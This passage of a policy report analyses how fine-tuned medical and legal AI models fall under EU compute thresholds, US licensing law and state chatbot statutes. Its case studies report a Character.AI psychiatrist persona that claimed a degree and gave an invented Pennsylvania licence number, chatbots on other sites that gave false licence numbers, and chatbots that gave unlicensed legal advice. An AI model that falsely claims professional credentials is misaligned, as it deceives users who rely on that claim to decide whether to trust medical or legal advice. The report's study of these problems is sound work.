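The company would need to process 5 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. At 1,000 tokens per question-answer pair and three passes through the data, that would take about 1.7 billion different pairs, and the company has 100,000.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out a part of the computation that grows with the length of the text but is negligible for a model this size. It also overstates the compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent, and an error many times larger would not change the answer here.

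The formula overestimates the compute used with LoRA. Training still passes the text forward through all 8 billion parameters and the error signal back through them, but it skips calculating changes to the frozen ones. That saves about two of the formula's six operations, so the real figure is nearer 10¹⁹ FLOP. Storing each frozen parameter in half a byte doesn't reduce the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

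The company could leave out the compute used to generate synthetic examples, because for a base model outside the systemic-risk category, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. Including it would still leave the total far below the fallback trigger. If a model with a trillion parameters wrote all 100 million tokens of the examples, it would use roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is more than the fine-tuning itself but less than a hundredth of the trigger.

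A much more ambitious firm that trained the same base model on 50 billion tokens of medical text, in three passes, would use 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 1/33 of the real trigger but about a fifth of the fallback, so such a firm should ask the base developer for its compute or token count.

### Whether the thresholds should catch such models

The thresholds do not cover the clinics' model, and the Commission intends this. It explains in its published answers that the high bar lets most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. California's legislature similarly said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that their models might need further legislation later.

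Besides the cost to small firms, another good argument for this position is that the harm from a medical fine-tune depends on who relies on its answers and for what, which laws on uses address directly. Hacker and Holweg, who want a broader test than the Commission's, make a similar point about a chatbot that endangers factory workers by retrieving out-of-date maintenance manuals. Tests for systemic risk might not detect the error, because they might check the answers against the same manuals. Hacker and Holweg would leave that case to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

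Even if the thresholds applied, they would do little for patients. A company that passed the one-third mark on a base model like this one would have to document its modification, adopt a copyright policy for its new data and publish a summary of that data. A company outside the EU would also need a representative there. The summary might help a hospital choose a model. But none of these duties would reveal an error in a child's dose, and the duty to test for dangerous behaviour applies only to models in the systemic-risk category.

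Critics answer that laws on uses work only when somebody declares a use. A hobbyist could fine-tune the same base model on medical questions and upload it under a meaningless name, with no description. Without a stated purpose, the model would fall outside EU device law and the high-risk rules that depend on it, and the fine-tuning would use thousands of times less compute than the one-third rule's threshold. The FDA could infer a medical purpose from the training data, but only if it learned that the model existed.

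Hacker and Holweg give another example of this gap. An organisation fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and releases it as a chatbot. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so if fine-tuners have no duties as providers, nobody has to test it.

The European think tank CERRE (2025) expects compute thresholds to become a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers the thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient, and cites research on how developers can stay below them, including by fine-tuning a smaller model. Ansari also cites work suggesting that rules focused on large cloud companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned, because people run them elsewhere.

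How serious the gap is depends on who downloads the hobbyist's file. A clinic that sets it up to help with diagnosis takes on legal duties under existing rules on devices and high-risk systems. A patient who runs it on a laptop has no such duties, and in practice no one else does either. People who put the file behind a chat window that invites users to "ask anything" fall between these cases. They can reach thousands of patients while claiming no medical purpose, and a regulator may never hear of them.

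The critics are right that nobody sees these models, but lowering the threshold would be a bad way to find them. It would have to fall to about 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach the clinics' model, and one chip can do that much computation in a working day. The threshold would then cover huge numbers of student projects, and nobody could tell from the compute figure which models gave medical advice or which were dangerous. Medical fine-tunes of the same Llama model have differed widely in safety, and none of them is likely to have used anywhere near one third of Llama's compute.

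### Triggers based on use, claims or reach

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule and adding what they call consequence scanning, a structured check of who could be harmed if the modified model fails, and how badly. A fine-tuner would become a provider if it passed the compute threshold or if the scan found major risks. Hacker and Holweg treat a change of field, such as turning a medical model into a legal one, as a substantial change, so adapting a general model to answer clinical questions would probably count too.

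They would also replace the present system, in which makers have either full duties or none. Makers of substantial modifications would do a risk assessment before release, in proportion to the change, while makers of minor ones would do an internal check and keep a record.

The company would have little extra work, because a medical device maker already has to analyse its risks. The burden would fall mainly on firms with no regulatory staff, and on regulators, who would have to judge thousands of self-assessments. The main weakness is that the fine-tuner does the scan, and a hobbyist who writes no description is unlikely to write a risk analysis.

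Regulators could interpret claims more broadly than European device law does now. If a model's page reports its scores on medical exams, regulators could treat that as evidence of a medical purpose, since the author is telling readers what the model is good at. The FDA's approach to intent already allows something like this. However, this would create uncertainty for universities, which routinely publish such scores with their research models.

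The number of users is another possible trigger. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that suggests using it to identify systemic risk. The operator of a service like Jacaranda's could easily report the number, but nobody knows it for a downloaded file. A clinic network would also have far too few users to count as a systemic risk, so medical services would need a much lower threshold, which nobody has proposed.

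New York now uses revenue instead of compute to define the "large" frontier developers that have extra duties, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A revenue test makes sense for distinguishing among rich companies, but it would exempt nearly every maker of medical fine-tunes.

### Registers and records of origin

A register would address the visibility problem directly. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary register in which people who modify general-purpose models record the main features of the result. They note that the AI Act's existing register covers only high-risk systems. An entry would take the company perhaps an hour. But a voluntary register attracts careful firms, and regulators most need information about the less careful ones.

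A compulsory register would have to apply at a point most models pass through, and hosting sites are the obvious choice. CERRE observes that the AI Act barely considers them, although they could be crucial for monitoring risks and sharing information. Hacker and Holweg would give them duties like those of online platforms, such as handling reports of harm. A site could ask every uploader whether the model is for health questions and which model it came from. The site would have to pay for checking the answers, and a cautious one might remove legitimate research models to avoid trouble. Determined uploaders could use another site.

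Still, asking uploaders which model they started from would help, even if only the honest ones answer truthfully. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a base model currently has no reliable way to warn the people who built on it. A record of each model's parent would provide one, and it needs only the base file's digital fingerprint, the date, the type of training data and a contact address. Google's count of models derived from MedGemma suggests that some of this information already exists, though the count may depend on what uploaders chose to declare.

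Hacker and Holweg also want a repository of original base models, so that investigators can check whether a fault was there before the modification. Storage isn't a serious obstacle, since an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers of hosted models may resist handing over their weights, but an open-weight developer has already published them. The company should keep its own untouched copy of the base model, which costs almost nothing, in case the developer takes the original down.

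### Safety tests after modification

The most direct alternative is to measure how the modification changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this.

The first gives each model a score in several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

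d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + …

Here C₁ is the original model's score in the first ability and C₁′ is the modified model's. If the scores in four abilities went from 3.0, 2.5, 3.2 and 2.8 to 3.4, 2.4, 3.2 and 2.9, the distance d would be 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if d passed a limit. Several small changes in the same direction add up to the same distance as one large change, so nobody can escape the limit by modifying a model in steps, as long as the regulator compares the result with the original.

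The second method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 if the models always choose the same option with certainty, and 0 if they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. This method picks up narrow changes that broad scores miss, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

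Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of their abilities. The second is probably better for a medical fine-tune, where a narrow change in answers about drug doses is what matters. Neither method is designed to detect weakened refusals, the best-documented danger of fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, but leave measuring tendencies to future work.

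They also considered proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, the amount of data and the number of parameters changed, but concluded that regulators can't trust any of these without experiments that link them to changes in behaviour. Methods such as LoRA use less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of compute can correspond to very different changes. They suggest that regulators run the experiments on the few most popular methods, and they expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome" until then.

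Hacker and Holweg also recommend a before-and-after comparison like the one for the clinics' model. Open weights make this easier, because the company has both the original and the fine-tuned model on its own machines. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can compare the two only while the vendor keeps the original available.

Requiring such tests of everyone would still be a mistake. Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests showed otherwise, but rejected the idea as too heavy a burden on small developers. Ansari cites researchers who would start with voluntary guidance and duties on base developers before regulating fine-tuners directly. That caution is sensible for a hobbyist's chess tutor, but much less convincing for a model that an organisation offers to patients, because the organisation can afford the tests and the patients can't run them.

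A testing duty is therefore best applied when someone offers a model to other people for health questions, whatever the model's page claims and however little compute went into it. For the hobbyist's upload, the hosting site could show whether anyone has published safety tests from before and after fine-tuning. The hobbyist could leave this field empty without penalty, and a clinic that saw it empty would know it had to do the testing itself.

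## Staying within the rules on practising medicine

The clinics' model falls below the compute thresholds by a factor of thousands, but medical licensing law applies to models of any size. It reserves certain work and titles for licence holders, and a single sentence in a chat window may be enough to break it.

### What a medical licence covers

In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors. A medical board checks a person's degree, exam results and supervised training, grants the licence, and can later suspend or revoke it. The FDA regulates products, and its clearance doesn't entitle software to practise medicine. A model that qualifies for the federal exemption for clinical decision support must still follow state licensing rules.

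States define medicine broadly. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which Cooley quotes, describes it as an "art and science" that aims to cure disease and preserve health. Taken literally, this definition could cover a cookbook for people with diabetes. In practice, the distinction is between general information and advice about a particular person. Cooley contrasts a chatbot that offers generic tips on managing stress with one that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis or treatment.

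Pennsylvania prohibits anyone without a licence from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise, or claiming that authority in any other way. A chatbot that never treats anyone could therefore still cause a violation by claiming to be authorised to practise.

In use A, only the doctor practises medicine. The doctor asks a question, weighs the answer and prescribes under their own licence, much as they would after consulting a textbook. This holds only if the doctor makes each decision themselves. If the clinic network had one doctor approve 120 drafted replies an hour, each reply would get 30 seconds, and a medical board could reasonably question whether the doctor was treating those patients.

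In use B, a patient describes chest pain and the model's answer goes straight to the patient. The network employs licensed doctors, but none of them gave that advice. Akin's *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (2026) adds that chatbots may also violate state limits on the corporate practice of medicine, which generally stop companies that doctors don't control from providing medical care.

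Whether software can "practise" medicine in the legal sense is an open question. Injury suits have begun to raise it, including one described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A state may not need to settle the question if the chatbot claims to hold a licence.

### Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot psychiatrist

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.AI, lets users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to. According to the complaint, the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie" from the many results. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

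The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number, PS306189.

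The character had about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April. The complaint doesn't define an interaction, so the figure may be a number of messages rather than people.

The Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The board can ask a court to stop the conduct without showing that it injured anyone, so one conversation with an investigator who wasn't ill could support a lawsuit. The board is seeking a preliminary injunction and a cease-and-desist order but no damages, according to Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). PPC Land reports that if the court finds unlawful practice, it must bar the company from continuing until it obtains a licence.

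Character Technologies answers that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. This argument has some force, since actors don't need a medical licence to play surgeons on television, and a person who opens a character labelled as a psychiatrist has in a sense asked for a performance.

But a patient who asks whether a doctor holds a local licence usually wants to know whether to trust the advice, and an invented licence number can only serve as false proof. Cooley also warns that a disclaimer may be evidence that a company knew the law. The board's claim about the false licence seems strong. It is harder to predict whether its broader claim, that a company practises medicine by letting a character talk this way, will succeed. The Shapiro Administration, the office of Pennsylvania's governor, has argued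 publicly that the Act covers "any individual or entity".

The deadline for the company's reply was postponed to 1 September (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*). On 12 October the company filed for bankruptcy, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but generally not a government's action to enforce its regulatory powers, and Pennsylvania isn't asking for money.

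Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In the notice, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises, they still describe the Pennsylvania board's claims as allegations and ask that any buyer remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

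By 3 December, a company backed by an investment fund had won the auction for the app and its models with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. An order against Character Technologies might have little effect once someone else owns the app, so the conditions of the sale could affect the future of characters like Emilie more than the lawsuit does.

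### Why the state sued the platform

Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, points out that Pennsylvania sued only the platform, not the user who created the character Emilie. This makes practical sense, because one order against the company could cover more than 18 million characters, while the user might be anonymous or live abroad.

A better legal reason is that the company's own language model generated the conversation on the company's servers, even though the user created the persona. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, says that either the company designed its product in a way that made this foreseeable or a user's customised bot improvised a backstory.

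If courts accept the state's theory, whoever offers the conversation to the public would probably be liable. This table applies that reasoning to the invented case. It extrapolates from one undecided complaint, so it is only a rough guide.

| Party | What it does | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Publishes a general model | Low |
| Hosting site | Stores the file for download | Low, but higher if visitors can chat with a "doctor" on the site |
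| Fine-tuner | Supplies a clinical model to the network | Moderate, and high if it runs the patient chat or advertises an "AI doctor" |
| Clinic network | Offers the model to patients (use B) | Highest |

A hosting site that only stores a model file has little in common with Character.AI, but the site resembles it much more if it also runs models in the browser and a user uploads one called "Dr. Emilie". American law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is disputed whether that protection covers text that a site's own computers generate.

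The fine-tuner's legal position depends partly on its training data. Suppose the clinicians who wrote the company's 100,000 answers used phrases like "in my practice, I usually start with". Fine-tuning raises the probability of that wording, so the model may start to talk as though it had patients. The company should remove such phrases and add examples in which a user asks about credentials and the model answers that it is software.

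It should also test whether the model claims a licence, for example by asking for its licence number in several states, late in long conversations and after an instruction to play a doctor. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes a similar check a month after the lawsuit, in which chatbots on five other sites all gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter had picked or written a doctor persona each time, so the result shows that chatbots readily keep up a role but doesn't measure how often they claim a licence unprompted. A simple filter that blocks any answer claiming a licence would catch most of these cases.

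None of this depends on the size of the model. An 8-billion-parameter model can invent a licence number as easily as a model a hundred times larger, because the number is only a few tokens long. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and uploads it without a description falls outside the EU's one-third rule, but anyone who presents that model to Pennsylvanians as a doctor risks an injunction.

The weak point in enforcement is detecting violations. The investigator found Emilie through a search box, but he couldn't have found a chatbot that way if it were open only to one network's patients. Pennsylvania relies partly on the public, who can use a form to report chatbots that give medical advice, and has a 12-member task force to assess possible cases.

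### Titles, therapy and disclosure

Pennsylvania used an existing law. Other states have written new ones, which differ in what they would require of the clinics.

| Approach | Examples | Effect on use A | Effect on use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing licensing law | Pennsylvania | Little, if the doctor decides | Risk if the model claims a licence or advises individuals |
| Limits on titles | California, Oregon, Delaware | Little | The model can't call itself a doctor or nurse |
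| Therapy bans | Illinois, Nevada, Vermont | Therapists can use AI within limits | The model can't provide therapy |
| Disclosure | Utah, Texas | Doctors may have to tell patients about AI | Patients must know they are talking to software |
| Special permission | Utah | Not needed | Allowed for a named task, on agreed terms |

Title laws are the simplest to obey. Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using nursing titles since January 2026, according to Health Law Advisor. California bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN, and bars interfaces that falsely suggest a licensed clinician is answering, so an avatar in a white coat could be risky there. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that a ban on misrepresenting licensed services was a common theme in twelve state laws on companion chatbots, nine of which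 take effect in 2027. A bill in New York would cover all licensed professions.

These laws cover only impersonation, so a model that discloses that it is software can recommend ten times the correct dose without violating them.

**Therapy bans** go further because they restrict the work itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. As Athni describes it, though, Tennessee's law is closer to a title law because it bans AI systems that claim to be mental health professionals.

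An Illinois law from August 2025 forbids AI to hold therapy conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or read a client's emotions. According to Lopopolo, the maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, compared with $15,000 in Nevada. Vermont's law, from June 2026, comes very close to separating AI services offered to the public from AI tools used by professionals. Digital Health Insights reports that companies can't offer the public mental health services through AI unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools if they first review and approve the services.

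The clinics' model answers any clinical question, so some patients will write to it about depression. In Illinois, the network would need to recognise those conversations, pass them to a licensed therapist, and immediately tell anyone who mentions suicide where to get help.

Illinois's regulator says the aim is for only licensed therapists to do therapy. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app that blocked its Illinois users, complains that the ban catches apps like its own "while leaving unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm", according to Newsday. The company has a commercial interest, but its complaint is partly right. Illinois does not restrict apps sold only as self-help, so a company that openly offers therapy has to leave the state, while the maker of a general chatbot that discusses the same problems can argue that its product does something else. European device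 law has a similar weakness, because it relies on the maker's stated purpose.

**Disclosure** is the lightest approach. Utah lets mental health chatbots operate if they identify themselves as AI before the first conversation, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks. A supplier that files a thorough safety policy with the state also gets a defence against claims of unlicensed practice. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* describes a defence of this kind that requires documentation and a licensed therapist's help in developing and reviewing the chatbot. Texas also requires disclosure for AI in diagnosis and treatment.

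Telling people they are talking to a machine prevents deception but probably does little to improve accuracy. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants knew they were using a language model, yet they chose the right course of action no more often than the control group.

### Utah's permissions for clinical AI

Utah has also let AI do work that normally needs a licence. In January 2026, it began a partnership with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions. Athni notes that the company markets an "AI doctor" while stating that the product is unlicensed and doesn't practise medicine. The state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, arguing that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about side effects, contraindications and whether the drug still suits the patient.

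The board has a point about refills, which are less routine than they look. A patient whose kidneys have got worse since the last prescription may need a lower dose of the same drug. An AI system can ask about new symptoms, but it can't notice what the patient doesn't report and the record doesn't contain.

Cooley reports that Utah also has an agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app. A state law gives companies regulatory flexibility if they operate on agreed terms.

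This resembles how a hospital trains a junior doctor, and it is good at finding common mistakes. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200. The chance that no such mistake occurs is about 61 percent (0.995¹⁰⁰) among the first 100 patients and about 8 percent among the first 500. The second stage is therefore much more likely to reveal the problem, but by then the patient already has the prescription.

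Those odds might be acceptable for mild skin creams, but not for chest pain. The network should therefore ask permission for one narrow task with a fixed list of outcomes, and keep sending everything else to a nurse. Utah's permission would apply only in Utah, and it wouldn't change whether the product is a medical device under federal law.

### What boards expect of a doctor who uses the model

Medical boards have direct power over the doctors in use A. A doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, whether the idea came from a colleague, a journal or a fine-tuned model. If the model recommends twice the labelled dose of a blood thinner and the doctor prescribes it, the doctor can't shift the blame to the software.

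Some states have written this expectation into their mental health laws. Maine allows AI support only if the professional takes full responsibility for its outputs, according to Orrick's *Maine*. Nevada requires professionals to check AI output before relying on it. A text from the Colorado General Assembly makes breaking the state's AI rules a violation of the law that licenses therapists, so a therapist who misuses a chatbot could face the same kind of disciplinary process as for other professional violations.

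General medicine has fewer specific rules so far. The Federation of State Medical Boards set up a workgroup in May 2026 to draft recommendations and model guidelines for boards, as Cooley reports. Until those appear, a careful doctor in the network would do a few things that any board is likely to look for:

- open the source behind a dose or diagnosis, and not just the model's summary of it;
- write their own reasons in the patient's record;
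- keep to the kinds of question that the company's instructions cover;
- report wrong answers to the network, which can pass them to the company.

Checking the model's answers takes time, and clinics usually buy the model to save time. A network that expects doctors to check every answer but judges them by how many patients they see makes it more likely that they will skip checks and fail an investigation. It would do better to allow time for checking and to spot-check records for answers that doctors copied without changes.

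The network's medical director has the most to lose in use B. Boards can generally discipline doctors who help someone else practise without a licence. It is unclear whether a board would treat a chatbot as "someone else", but a doctor who approves a patient service would be easier for a board to pursue than a software company in another state.

### Whether to license the software itself

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. So have Bakul Patel, who used to lead the FDA's work on digital health, and David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology.

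For the clinics' model, a licence on that pattern could mean an exam, supervised work, a defined scope of practice, renewal every few years and a board able to suspend the licence. Like the FDA's competency approach, this is attractive because medicine already has a way of deciding whether to trust people who will face questions nobody predicted.

A licence would also provide a lawful way to carry out use B. At present, careful and careless networks operate in the same legal grey area, and the careful ones get little credit for their nurses, tests and logs.

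The objection that software cannot be disciplined is a good argument against licensing a model, but a weaker one against licensing the organisation that runs it. Fear of losing a licence, and with it a livelihood, shapes how doctors behave long before any hearing. A model has nothing to lose, but the organisation can lose money, customers and the right to operate. The distinction matters for open-weight models because a board could suspend the clinic network's licence and stop the service the same day, but it couldn't recall other copies of the file.

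Another objection is that a model, unlike a doctor, can be replaced by a different version after passing an exam. Retraining may remove its refusals in an afternoon, so a licence would have to apply to one exact combination of parameters, instructions and filters. With an open-weight model, an inspector could at least check the parameters by their digital fingerprint.

The exam is probably the weakest part of the analogy. A medical exam samples a doctor's knowledge, and boards can infer the rest from years of shared training and common sense. That inference is unsafe for language models, because their benchmark scores have been a poor guide to how well real users do with them. A flawed model can also make the same mistake on the same day in every clinic that uses it, whereas a flawed doctor harms only their own patients. The proposal's supervised practice on real cases is much more convincing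 than the exam that would precede it.

Federal law may also limit what states can do. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, though Cooley notes that the order doesn't itself override any state law. The device statute is an older and more specific obstacle. It bars states from adding their own safety or effectiveness requirements for a medical device. FDA's regulations on that clause allow states to license the healing professions, so the clause probably poses little threat to Pennsylvania's suit. A state exam for software would be more vulnerable because it would closely resemble a second device approval.

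According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, because states have traditionally regulated doctors.

The states don't agree with each other either. Delaware's new law bars nonhuman entities from practising medicine there and forbids anyone to license them to do so. A clinic network could one day hold a permit for its model in Utah but break the law by using it in Delaware.

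## Law, finance and other licensed professions

Medical device regulators can demand evidence before a product is sold, but no regulator does this for software that gives legal, tax or engineering advice. States license people in those fields, reserve certain work for them, and act afterwards if someone does that work badly or without a licence. Financial regulators watch firms more closely, but they don't approve firms' language models before use.

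Suppose the company from the clinics' example fine-tunes the same 8-billion-parameter base model on 100,000 questions and answers about rented housing. A law firm uses it first, and a lawyer reads every answer. Later, a tenants' charity opens it to the public. The FDA and Europe's notified bodies have no authority over it, because advice about rent has no medical purpose. The training compute is as far below the thresholds as in the clinics' example. Nobody will ask the company for a test result before launch, so the main legal question is whether someone is practising law without a licence.

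### Where information becomes advice

Each US state decides who may practise law there. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), the usual rule is that people without a licence may explain the law in general but may not apply it to someone's particular situation, draft legal documents for other people or represent them in court.

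A single conversation can move from legal information to legal advice. In New York, a landlord who wants to raise the rent by 5 percent or more must give 30, 60 or 90 days' notice, depending mainly on how long the tenant has lived there. A model that explains this rule is giving information. If a tenant then writes that she has lived in her flat for three years and got 45 days' notice, and the model replies that she can keep paying the old rent until 90 days have passed, it is giving advice. That is the answer she wanted, but it could be wrong if her flat is rent-stabilised, because other rules govern those renewals.

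The law firm is in the same position as the doctors in use A, because its lawyers answer for the advice. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover competence, checking AI-assisted work, disclosure to clients and fees.

England and Wales reserve only a short list of legal activities, such as conducting litigation, and anyone may give legal advice. The charity could open its service there as long as the model didn't run tenants' court cases. In most US states, it would be taking a legal risk.

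### An audit of 23 chatbots

Escher and colleagues created a test based on the distinction between information and advice. They collected 65 court decisions on unlicensed legal work in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. In one, a company drafted a court document for an Ohio couple facing foreclosure and told them to file it themselves. The company had to refund its $995 fee and stop giving legal advice in Ohio.

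For each case, the researchers described the client's situation in the first person and wrote three requests for help that the court had reserved for lawyers. The Ohio conversation asks which documents to file, then asks the chatbot to write them, then asks what other authorities to cite. The researchers put the conversations to 23 chat models released between 2023 and 2026, of which 17 were open-weight. They ran each one three times with the user's state mentioned and three times without:

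23 models × 65 cases × 3 requests × 2 versions × 3 runs = 26,910 responses

Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, marked each response against a checklist for that request and found legal advice in 58.4 percent of responses. Rates ranged from 20.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice significantly more often. Mentioning the state raised the rate for 21 of the 23 models.

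Most responses (81 percent) also suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation. But the share that did fell by a median of 12.6 percentage points between the first request and the second, similar to the way medical models became less safe over a conversation.

A developer's policy may have a large effect on how often its models give legal advice. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The 2026 version dropped this instruction. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. The two models also differ in size and price, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the policy change.

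The 58.4 percent figure comes from requests that the researchers wrote to draw out forbidden help, so it does not measure how often everyday legal chats break the law. The checklists are also strict, and a template or a single case citation can count as advice even with a disclaimer. They follow what judges said about human helpers, and courts may treat software differently. The marking model agreed less well with the two human annotators (κ of 0.62 and 0.59) than they agreed with each other (0.78), so the figure could be off by a fair amount.

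The lawyers' comments are more useful to anyone building such a model. Four practising lawyers each read ten conversations in their own field. They mainly complained that the chatbots didn't ask for the facts a lawyer would need. For example, the chatbots didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, the chatbots suggested methods such as filing for bankruptcy without asking whether delay would help them. An immigration lawyer objected to a chatbot that asked about arrests and overstayed visas, because no professional duty of confidentiality protects the answers.

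None of the 23 models was a legal fine-tune. The tenancy model would probably give advice more often than its base model, because the company trained it on questions followed directly by answers. The company could improve the advice by adding examples in which the model first asks how long the tenant has lived there and whether the flat is rent-stabilised, but this would not make the advice lawful. Open weights help with confidentiality, since the conversations stay on the charity's own server, but a landlord's lawyer might still be able to demand the logs in a lawsuit.

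### False advertising and a suit from the other side

The US government's best-known action against a legal chatbot concerned its advertising. DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, said the company never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to check its quality. The final order, in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

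DoNotPay also may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer without sufficient evidence. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), a set of replies to public comments, explains that this covers claims about any professional service. Commenters had asked the agency to require audits, warnings about inaccurate advice and limits on data collection, and it refused all of these requests. By the same reasoning, the tenancy company would need evidence, such as results from blind grading by lawyers, to advertise "a lawyer in your pocket", but it would not have to test anything if it made no such claim.

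Nippon Life, an insurer, has sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practicing law without a license. Nippon had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then helped her challenge the settlement. By Nippon's count, 21 motions, a subpoena, eight notices and statements, and a new lawsuit followed, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

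In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and of interfering with a contract. OpenAI has asked the judge to end the case. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person", and that the people to pursue are those who misuse it to file bad motions. The case was still pending on 9 October.

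Escher and colleagues note that courts generally look at the work done, whatever medium delivers it, and the company behind a tool is a legal person. Both points weaken the argument that a tool can't practise law. Kalish points out that Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which would fit such a company better than the older statute for unlicensed individuals that Nippon relies on.

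Nippon's larger difficulty may be that the advice went to its opponent, Dela Torre. States restrict legal practice mainly to protect clients from incompetent helpers, and Dela Torre isn't suing. If Nippon wins anyway, a landlord who had to answer 21 motions from a tenant could try the same claim against the charity that advised the tenant.

### Places that let software give legal help

For more than twenty years, Texas has excluded software from its definition of practising law if it carries a clear disclaimer. The legislature made this change after a federal court found in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, amounted to practising law. The developer of a tenancy-law model with such a disclaimer would have a good argument that the model is exempt, though lawmakers had form-filling programs in mind.

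Other jurisdictions approve individual providers. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let selected companies offer legal services that its ordinary rules forbid, including some delivered through software. It collects data from these companies on harm to clients. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The client approves each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for the work.

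### New York's S7263

New York lawmakers have tried to write one chatbot rule for many professions. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill, S7263, in April 2025, and its text changed substantially in May 2026. The current version is in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains the original.

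| | Original text | Text since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
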